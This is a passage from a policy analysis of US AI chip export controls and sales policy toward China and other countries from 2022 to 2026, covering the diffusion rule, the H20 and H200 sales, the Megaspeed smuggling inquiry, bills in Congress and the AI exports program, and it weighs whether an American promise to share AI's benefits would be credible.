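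The controls' largest effect was probably on who bought Chinese chips. Beijing had been paying for chip factories since 2014, but Chinese AI companies still preferred Nvidia's chips and could buy them freely. From 2022 they had to consider domestic suppliers, and a supplier with demanding customers improves faster. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June 2026 analysts expected Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon to dominate China's AI server market. But the controls also denied Chinese factories the equipment they needed to serve those customers. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another analyst in The Cipher Brief, thinks equipment is now the main limit on Chinese output. No study has yet measured the net effect of the added demand and the lost equipment on Chinese chipmaking.

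In *US-China* (2026), Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, suggests that American sales policy can't change China's course. He was responding to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, who argued that selling chips to China would keep it dependent. Scissors compares this to trying to addict someone who has their own lab. He thinks Huang and others fail to grasp Xi's demonstrated intent to make China less dependent and ignore China's successes so far.

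If Scissors is right about Xi, the controls did not cause the drive, and China's spending is weaker evidence of how it views recent American policy. But American behavior has still shaped Xi's aim over the longer run. ZTE's near-collapse showed Chinese leaders the danger of depending on American suppliers. Some American officials confirm that danger when they describe dependence as the purpose of selling chips, which gives Beijing reason to distrust American offers to sell as well as refusals.

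### The value of a later promise

If China succeeds in making its own chips, an American promise to share AI's benefits would be worth less to it. Suppose that, in the two-period example from the first section, a domestic chip industry adds 1 to China's payoff if it races or if the leader shuts it out. A kept promise is then worth only 3 more to China than a broken one, instead of 4, and holding back is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds one third, instead of one quarter.

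China's chip industry could make the promise to share AI's benefits more believable. If the leader broke the promise, a China with good chips of its own could resume the race or sell AI to the countries the leader had shut out. If that harmed the leader enough, it would work like the treaty penalty described earlier, and even a leader otherwise inclined to withhold the benefits would prefer to share them.

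China's leverage would depend on how well its chip factories do. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030. It compares strict enforcement of the controls with a looser policy under which Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
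|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |
| Rented access | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |

By these estimates, China would end up about equally far behind whether it succeeded in making its own chips but lost access to American ones, or kept that access but made few of its own. However, Washington can withdraw the rented access but not the Chinese factories.

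This leverage may not lead to sharing. A fearful United States might treat a stronger Chinese chip industry as a reason to keep withholding. If Chinese chip production grows slowly and export controls are strictly enforced, China will be 17 times behind. It would then have the most to gain from a promise to share, but very little power to hold the United States to it.

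## The AI diffusion rule of 2025

China is a military rival, so American policy toward China cannot show how the United States treats countries it has little reason to fear. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a rule that also covered those countries, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to almost any destination and limited how many chips most countries could import. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

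### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of them could import chips without a license once it certified that it would not pass them on to prohibited users. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes this as effectively no restriction. Eligibility depended on the company's headquarters as well as the data center's location, so a Swiss company's data center in Germany did not qualify.

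The bottom group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them.

All other countries were in the middle group, including 17 of the 27 EU members, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states. Until then, Swiss, Israeli and Indian companies had been able to buy advanced chips without a license, while the Gulf states had needed one since 2023. For each middle-group country, BIS would normally approve licenses up to a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, then refuse further applications. That total equals 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, but only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because BIS capped computing power rather than the number of chips.

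Smaller buyers outside the bottom group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license if they certified that they were within the limit. These orders would not have counted toward a country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed exports. A government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, puts the limit well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. That limit would have been enough for most hospitals and universities.

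### What Switzerland could have imported

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per company per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million for the country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for the country | 100,000 |
| Validated Swiss operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

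A Swiss cloud company that ordered 60,000 H100s, or 948 million TPP, would have exceeded Switzerland's entire cap. The Swiss government could have raised the cap by up to 100 percent by giving Washington assurances, but this one order would still have used most of it.

The Swiss company would have done better to become a validated end user, a data center operator that BIS had vetted in advance. Each validated operator had its own limit in each country, and its chips did not count toward the country's cap. The company could have had its 60,000 H100s by the second quarter of 2025, when its limit rose to 949.5 million TPP. By 2027 it could have had more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed the whole country under ordinary licenses.

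To qualify, the company would have had to accept the conditions that BIS set for validated operators. These required it to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, and to follow American limits on investment in China as if it were an American company. They barred anyone who had worked for the Chinese government from entering its data centers unescorted. The company would also have had to meet the American government's own security standards for sensitive data, keep windows out of its server rooms, report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year and open its records to inspection. It would have needed permission from BIS to train a frontier model outside the top group. The Swiss government would have needed an arrangement with Washington, and if either government withdrew from it, the company could have lost its status.

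An American cloud company could instead have obtained one approval for data centers in all countries outside the bottom group. It would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the top group, with no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Switzerland.

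### The control on model weights

BIS also placed export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about two months, while the 1,700 allowed as a small order would take more than four and a half years. A middle-group country's cap was therefore large enough to train a model at this threshold, and even half of its licensed chips could have done so in about four months.

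Applications to send controlled weights to any company based outside the top group faced a presumption of denial, so BIS would have treated a Swiss company much like a Chinese one. An American company could still have kept its weights in a secure data center in Switzerland and sold access to the model. BIS also let validated operators rent out chips for running models, and said it would restrict this only if it restricted data centers in the United States in the same way. Middle-group countries could use the best American models, but most could not hold copies of them, so countries friendly to the United States had dependency-based access.

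BIS exempted open-weight models from the control, as the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* points out. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

### Objections from governments and industry

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. The rule also divided the EU's single market by imposing a cap on Polish companies but not German ones. Poland, which hosts American troops, protested separately, and the Swiss government raised its own exclusion with American officials.

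The cap would have affected some countries sooner than others. India's national AI program was arranging for about 19,000 chips in early 2025, fewer than the cap allowed, so Indian companies had more reason to worry about later years. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were planning data centers that would need far more chips than the cap allowed.

Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft asked the new administration to take American allies out of the middle group. Both companies stood to lose sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argued against the rule in more detail. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* counts 120 capped countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, which it calls close allies. It argues that American chipmakers need foreign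 revenue to pay for research, and that the caps would send customers to Chinese suppliers.

The argument about lost revenue is stronger than the one about Chinese competition, at least for the years the caps covered. Huawei still could not meet demand in September 2026, so it could hardly have supplied 120 other countries in 2025. But governments plan data centers many years ahead, and a buyer that expected to reach its cap in 2027 had reason to look for another supplier before then.

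### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It also promised to formally repeal the rule and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, at the start of a Gulf tour that produced several large chip agreements.

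The formal repeal took another 18 months. In August 2026 the government's online edition of its regulations, eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, still contained the exception for the top group. Exporters had to work out which parts of the text still applied. The diffusion rule had rewritten the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so when BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed. In June 2026 BIS said it was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The uncertainty had lasted 13 months and concerned the buyers that Washington most wanted to keep from getting the chips.

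BIS finally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that the repeal covered the control on model weights and several license exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chipmakers and its claim to regulate advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent. BIS (2026) did not mention the repeal in its press release about the new rule.

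### Conditional sharing or a ranking of friends

The diffusion rule was the most detailed plan the United States has produced for giving other countries conditional access to AI hardware. Like O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, it offered chips to countries that accepted safeguards. In the preamble, BIS wrote that advanced models could improve access to health care, education and food around the world if validated organizations ran them securely. Small buyers needed no license, and the rule set out in advance what larger buyers had to do to get more chips. The 2022–2024 controls on China contained nothing comparable. However, *Chips for Peace* would have required members to share benefits, while the rule only let countries buy chips at full price.

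Countries in the middle group had good reason to see the rule as a ranking. Switzerland, with 9 million people, had the same cap as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The cap allowed about 5,600 H100s per million people in Switzerland and 35 in India. A flat cap makes little sense as a way of distributing benefits, but it makes some sense if BIS was worried about large clusters, since a cluster is as powerful in a small country as in a large one.

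The location limits on validated operators are the best evidence about American motives. They suggest that, besides keeping chips from China, the United States wanted to keep most of the world's AI computing power at home and in a few partner countries. Fear that chips would reach China explains the guards, inspections and customer lists, but not why an American company that met all of these conditions still could not put more than 7 percent of its computing power in Switzerland. BIS might also have worried that a host government would seize the chips or use them as leverage, and the conditions did require operators to plan against seizure. That worry is easier to understand for a country with weak ties to Washington than for Switzerland or Poland.

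The rule is only mild evidence against the promise to share, because a country that intended to share AI's benefits might also have wanted to keep frontier training in a few countries while offering AI services everywhere. It is stronger evidence of what the United States would be likely to share. Under the rule, even friendly countries in the middle group would have received services and limited numbers of chips, but not the weights of the best models. China would probably not get better terms after losing an AI race.

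### What its withdrawal taught

The withdrawal made more chips available to most of the middle group, but it is weak evidence of generosity. Washington gave up no revenue by letting American companies sell more, and a government that wanted the money but did not want to share AI's benefits would have done the same. Washington said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with other governments. Both had protested before the decision, and the public record does not show whose protests mattered more.

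The rule's short life is more informative, because it matters whatever the motive was. Two weeks after the announcement, the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. That was partly right. BIS kept restricting chips, but the new administration dropped the rule's caps and conditions within four months, without a vote in Congress.

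A rival therefore has to estimate both whether the present government is sincere and whether a sharing policy would survive a change of government. Suppose China were 90 percent sure that the current administration would share, but saw only a 70 percent chance that the next one would continue to. The probability that sharing lasts would then be 63 percent. In the earlier example, holding back under chip controls was worthwhile only if that probability was above 75 percent, so even near certainty about the current administration would not be enough.

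The reversal also makes countries less likely to offer concessions before they receive access. A company that began replacing its Chinese equipment in January 2025 to qualify as a validated operator would have found by May that it no longer needed to. No government seems to have obtained a higher cap by giving assurances. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the official country lists, shows no names under the heading for such governments in July 2025.

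The United States has since treated countries that had the same cap very differently. By August 2026, BIS had approved government agencies in the United Arab Emirates, including the armed forces, to receive advanced chips without a license, according to the regulations as copied by CustomsMobile. Singapore's cap was dropped in May 2025, but in November 2026 BIS imposed a license requirement on most advanced chips sent there, citing the risk that they would be diverted. Under the diffusion rule, both governments could at least have known in advance how many chips they would get and what they had to do to get more.

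## Chip sales for a fee and repeated policy reversals, 2025–2026

The United States dropped the AI diffusion rule after a change of president, but its policy on selling chips to China also changed repeatedly under a single president. Between April and December 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of a weakened Nvidia chip, allowed them in return for a share of the revenue, and then allowed sales of a chip almost seven times as powerful. A year later, Congress was preparing to ban sales of the next generation.

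### The H20, blocked and released

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the 2023 limits. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In a CNBC interview that month, he made his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

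In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Lawyers doubted the deal was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications. The deal also fits poorly with the reason for the original block, because paying the Treasury doesn't keep the chips out of supercomputers. Officials who were mainly worried about supercomputers could have asked for inspections instead.

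The deal had little effect on China's chip supply. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The affiliates rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which put any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms under the same restrictions as its owners. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule closed this loophole, but it also covered thousands of companies at once, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

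China responded on October 9 with broad new export controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, China suspended its new controls and BIS suspended its rule, each for a year. The BIS suspension began on November 10, 2025, six weeks after the rule took effect. The rule would return on November 10, 2026, unless Washington acted again.

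Beijing could learn from this that it can gain access by threatening a supply that American industry cannot replace. The United States gave way on a security rule soon after China made such a threat, even though China had done nothing to address the security concern behind the rule.

### The H200, for a quarter of the price

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take a 25 percent cut. On the same day, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*, the Justice Department announced a crackdown on an operation that smuggled H200s to China. Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 had set the aim of the largest possible lead, called Trump's decision "nuts".

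In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a limit on memory speed. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualified for this review, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, did not. The main conditions, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), were that Nvidia could ship China no more than half of what it sold to American customers and had to check its buyers to prevent military use. The government collected its 25 percent as an import fee. This was possible because the chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing on their way to China.

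Selling China a chip one generation behind the best resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022, but BIS again set a fixed limit.

Very few of the chips arrived, because Beijing held back most imports to protect its own chip industry. The researcher Erich Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is fewer than the 50,000 H100 equivalents that the diffusion rule would have allowed Switzerland under ordinary licenses. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed chips.

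### Two summits

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Nvidia received H200 licenses in May. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the licenses were part of the diplomacy.

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, speed up work on military crisis communications and continue a joint Board of Trade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Senate Democrats had spent the week accusing Trump of bargaining away export controls, and the White House replied that his administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

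### Megaspeed and the chips that arrive without licenses

License decisions determine only some of the chips Chinese companies can use. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China, until BIS restricted them in November 2026. American officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips were smuggled into China, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

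Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also examines Megaspeed, a company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of them. The missing 50,000 exceeded the number of H200s that had entered China under license. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. The 50,000 is therefore an upper estimate of how many chips Megaspeed might have smuggled.

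Grunewald also checks whether a buyer could have used its chips where it said they were. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The power estimate can be checked using the average of about $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips, which would need just over 100 megawatts if each used about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The power requirement makes it doubtful that all the servers stayed in Thailand, but it does not show where they went.

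The evidence for other claims is weaker. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, some of which may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling, but the charges alone don't prove that they did it.

If Grunewald is roughly right, the controls denied China much less than they appeared to. But a rival can't count smuggled chips as evidence of goodwill, because the American government was prosecuting people for selling them. Rented chips are only slightly better evidence, since Washington allowed the rentals for years but could end them with a new rule.

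### The investigation and Nvidia's chief executive

Officials have confirmed little about the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Neither had announced charges as of their joint statement on November 17, 2026.

According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the rest of the account comes mostly from unnamed officials. They told *The New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had given permission. Kessler reportedly told his staff to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Singapore's government says it asked the United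 States for help in September 2025 and received little.

In November 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials reportedly suspect of being a Chinese spy. He resigned on November 12 (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). Eleven days later, the board reinstated him after Trump intervened. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

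On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, though he had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of this. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that two senators asked in March whether his remarks had influenced the decision to license sales. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang maintained at the hearing that Nvidia had followed the law, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

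Beijing can see that the president, who sets the terms of chip sales, has a close personal relationship with the chipmaker's chief executive, though this evidence doesn't establish that anyone traded licenses for favors. A policy that depends on such a relationship could change when either man leaves his post.

### Three bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the president. In December 2025, less than two weeks after the H200 announcement, Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales. The draft would have given lawmakers notice of any chip sale to an adversary if the chips were at least as capable as the H20.

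By December 2026 that bill had become stricter, and congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two others to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and restricts remote access |
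| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and gives allies 150 days to align their own controls |

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before questioning Huang. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text of the defense bill, so none of the three bills was law. Their prospects are good, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed before the final vote.

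Companies have fought the new bills too. According to Roll Call, an industry group that includes Nvidia and Google warned that foreign buyers would distrust American technology if the government even seemed to be gaining more control over it.

Scott's reasons for supporting the bills may interest Beijing more than the bills' details. In his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), he said the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner and described the aim as "preserving our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". He was one senator speaking to a domestic audience, but his aim, like Sullivan's in 2022, has no stated end point.

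### What a sale reveals about the seller

The H200 decision was the largest relaxation of the chip controls since they began, but it is ambiguous evidence that the United States would share AI's benefits. Beijing has to consider at least three explanations for it. The United States may have acted out of goodwill, been offered a good price, or not believed that AGI was near.

Goodwill would explain why the administration issued licenses around the time of a friendly visit, but it explains less well why the government demanded a quarter of the chips' price. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes that the countries that gain most from AI pay to share its benefits, whereas here the American government collected money from the sale. The administration may also have been showing goodwill toward Nvidia, which had lobbied hard for access to the Chinese market.

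The direct revenue is too small to explain much. Faisal reports that Nvidia made about $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China. Even 25 percent of that would have been only $600 million, a tiny amount next to the federal budget. But the United States could also have received concessions from China in trade talks, as Lutnick's comment about magnets suggests. A government that trades access for concessions might keep doing so after winning the AI race, and a country with money or minerals to offer would then get something. That is different from a promise to share, because the government could demand more once it had no competitors.

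The sale would look much less generous if those who approved it did not believe in AGI. Brookings argued for loosening the controls in February 2026, starting from a question Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman had asked in *Foreign Affairs* about whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or reach a plateau. If superintelligence is close and depends on the best chips, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, so strict controls make sense. But Brookings argued that scaling had "hit a wall", that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that Chinese companies were producing good models with Chinese chips. On that view, strict controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

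AI has advanced so quickly since February that the premise of a plateau no longer holds. Losing the Chinese market is still a concern, but it must now be weighed against a much larger possible harm to security. Whether officials held a similar view in December 2025 matters more for judging American intentions than whether Brookings was right. If they did, they believed they were giving up little by selling the H200, so the sale is almost no evidence of what they would do with a technology they believed to be decisive.

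The US government's recent conduct is consistent with this explanation. It adopted the term "super intelligence" in the autumn of 2026 and restricted remote access to chips in November. In December, a White House spokesperson said that the most advanced chips must go to American "SI innovators". The government may have become less willing to share chips as it came to see them as more important, which would be a bad sign for a promise that takes effect when chips matter most. The Megaspeed scandal could also explain the tightening, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

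The H200 sale should change Beijing's estimate of whether the United States would share AI's benefits very little, because the sale has so many possible motives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a United States willing to share would have sold the chip on these terms 50 percent of the time, and an unwilling one 45 percent. A rival that initially saw a 30 percent chance that the United States was willing to share would raise that to about 32 percent.

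Lutnick's remark about addiction, which confirmed Chinese fears of dependence, could more than cancel that gain. He was probably trying to reassure American critics of the sale, but he had no reason to invent a motive that would offend the customer. If a withholder's officials were twice as likely as a sharer's to make such a remark, the belief would fall from 0.32 to 0.19, which is lower than if there had been no sale.

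### Whether a promise would outlast its maker

The reversals themselves are weak evidence of whether the United States would share AI's benefits. A government that wanted to share them and one that wanted to withhold them would both face companies that want to sell chips, legislators who want to stop the sales, and a rival with minerals to bargain with, so either might change course several times in two years. The reversals, like the short life of the diffusion rule, are much stronger evidence of whether any promise would last.

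| Policy | Announced | Dropped or suspended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Block on the H20 | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| AI diffusion rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Ban on H100- and H200-class chips | October 2022 | December 2025 | 3 years |
| Ban on Nvidia's most advanced chips | October 2022 | Still in force | 4 years |

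Suppose the United States sincerely promised to share AI's benefits, but had a 20 percent chance each year of abandoning the policy. The policy would then have about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five years. In the earlier example, holding back was worthwhile for a rival facing chip controls only if *p* exceeded three quarters. Even if the promise were certain to be sincere, the annual chance of abandonment would have to be below 6 percent for the policy's chance of surviving five years to exceed that threshold.

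A defender of American policy can reply that if Washington can drop a promise quickly, it can also drop a ban, and that the H200 decision shows it will. On this view, denying China access now is poor evidence that it will be excluded permanently. For example, if each year there were a 30 percent chance that the United States switched from denial to access, or from access to denial, China would have about an even chance of having access five years after a ban.

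This fairly answers the claim that the 2022 controls prove China will never get American AI. It does less to make a promise of access attractive, because five years after gaining access, China would also have about an even chance of being without it. In the example from China's drive to make its own chips, relying on American supply was worthwhile only if the probability of access lasting was above about 0.73.

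The table also shows that Washington has changed its policy on older chips and on subsidiaries but has kept Nvidia's best chips from China under two presidents. The White House therefore has some justification for calling its policy "very consistent". Under a lead-then-share strategy, China would have to believe that the United States will one day share the benefits of its best AI, even though it has consistently withheld its best hardware.

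The flexibility might not survive an American victory either. China got the affiliates rule suspended by threatening the supply of rare earths, but with a decisive lead in AI, the United States might find substitutes or no longer fear the threat. Nvidia would still want to sell, but the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales that the president approved. In Fearon's terms, Congress is preparing to tie the government's hands, which could make American policy more predictable. So far it has proposed to bind the government only to deny chips, and no bill before it would penalize a future president for refusing to share AI's benefits.

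## The American AI exports program and the fear of being cut off

While members of Congress worked to stop the most advanced chips from reaching China, the Trump administration was organizing sales of complete AI systems to most other countries. President Trump created the American AI exports program in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). In it he wrote that the worldwide adoption of American AI would strengthen relationships with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance". The program is the closest current American policy to an offer of AI's benefits, so a rival can use it to judge what such an offer is worth to the countries that accept it.

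### What the program sells

The program promotes "full-stack" packages, meaning everything a customer needs to use AI. The call for proposals, which the Commerce Department published in the Federal Register (2026), lists five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for collecting and labeling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
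5. applications for fields such as health care, education and agriculture

Companies apply as a consortium, which has to cover all five layers. An American company with no foreign parent must lead it. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, though it can accept less. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. Chinese companies can't be members, subcontractors or local partners.

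Foreign companies can join the program. In exceptional cases, a "national champion" can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in packages for its own country. The Commerce Department also favors proposals for markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

Commerce adds successful packages to a menu that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. It may also introduce the sellers to foreign officials, move their export license applications up the queue and refer them to federal lenders. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the agencies that are supposed to help, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation. Loans from these two lenders could make AI affordable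 for some poorer countries, bringing the program a little closer to the benefit sharing that O'Keefe proposed in *Chips for Peace*.

But Commerce guarantees neither financing nor an export license, even for a package it has approved. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, adds that every package must comply with export controls. A foreign hospital could therefore choose an approved package and still not receive the chips. The call for proposals neither limits prices nor requires sellers to keep supplying a customer.

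The program mostly offers dependency-based access. Buyers can keep chips once they are delivered, but most leading American models run on computers that their developers or cloud companies control, and customers pay for access. Those companies can stop the service, and the US government can order them to do so.

### Thirty-three packages

The order gave Commerce 90 days to establish the program, according to a copy of the White House text. Commerce did not open applications until April 2026, more than eight months after the order. In July it announced that it had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

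On November 16, 2026, Commerce approved 33 consortia for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, several of which lead more than one consortium. It says selection brings government support rather than a contract. Since November 30, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

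Before the Commerce Department had chosen any companies, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft rather than as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, a business software company that was later selected, illustrates their concern. It says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'*. If Salesforce would have sold the same software without the program, its selection gives foreign countries little they could not already buy.

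No foreign buyer appears to have signed a contract for any of the 33 packages by early December, which is unsurprising because Commerce had chosen them less than three weeks earlier. The largest recent agreement came through direct talks with Qatar's government. On November 23, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement does not mention the exports program.

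Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000 of the chips, and the other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies will operate. The agreement sets rules for physical and remote access to the chips and requires checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. If all the chips were Nvidia B200s, they would have almost 14 times the computing power that the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have allowed Qatar under ordinary licenses.

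### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a related partnership called Pax Silica, which it launched at a summit in Washington in December 2025. Members sign a nonbinding declaration to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers, and to depend less on suppliers that might coerce them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first members. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

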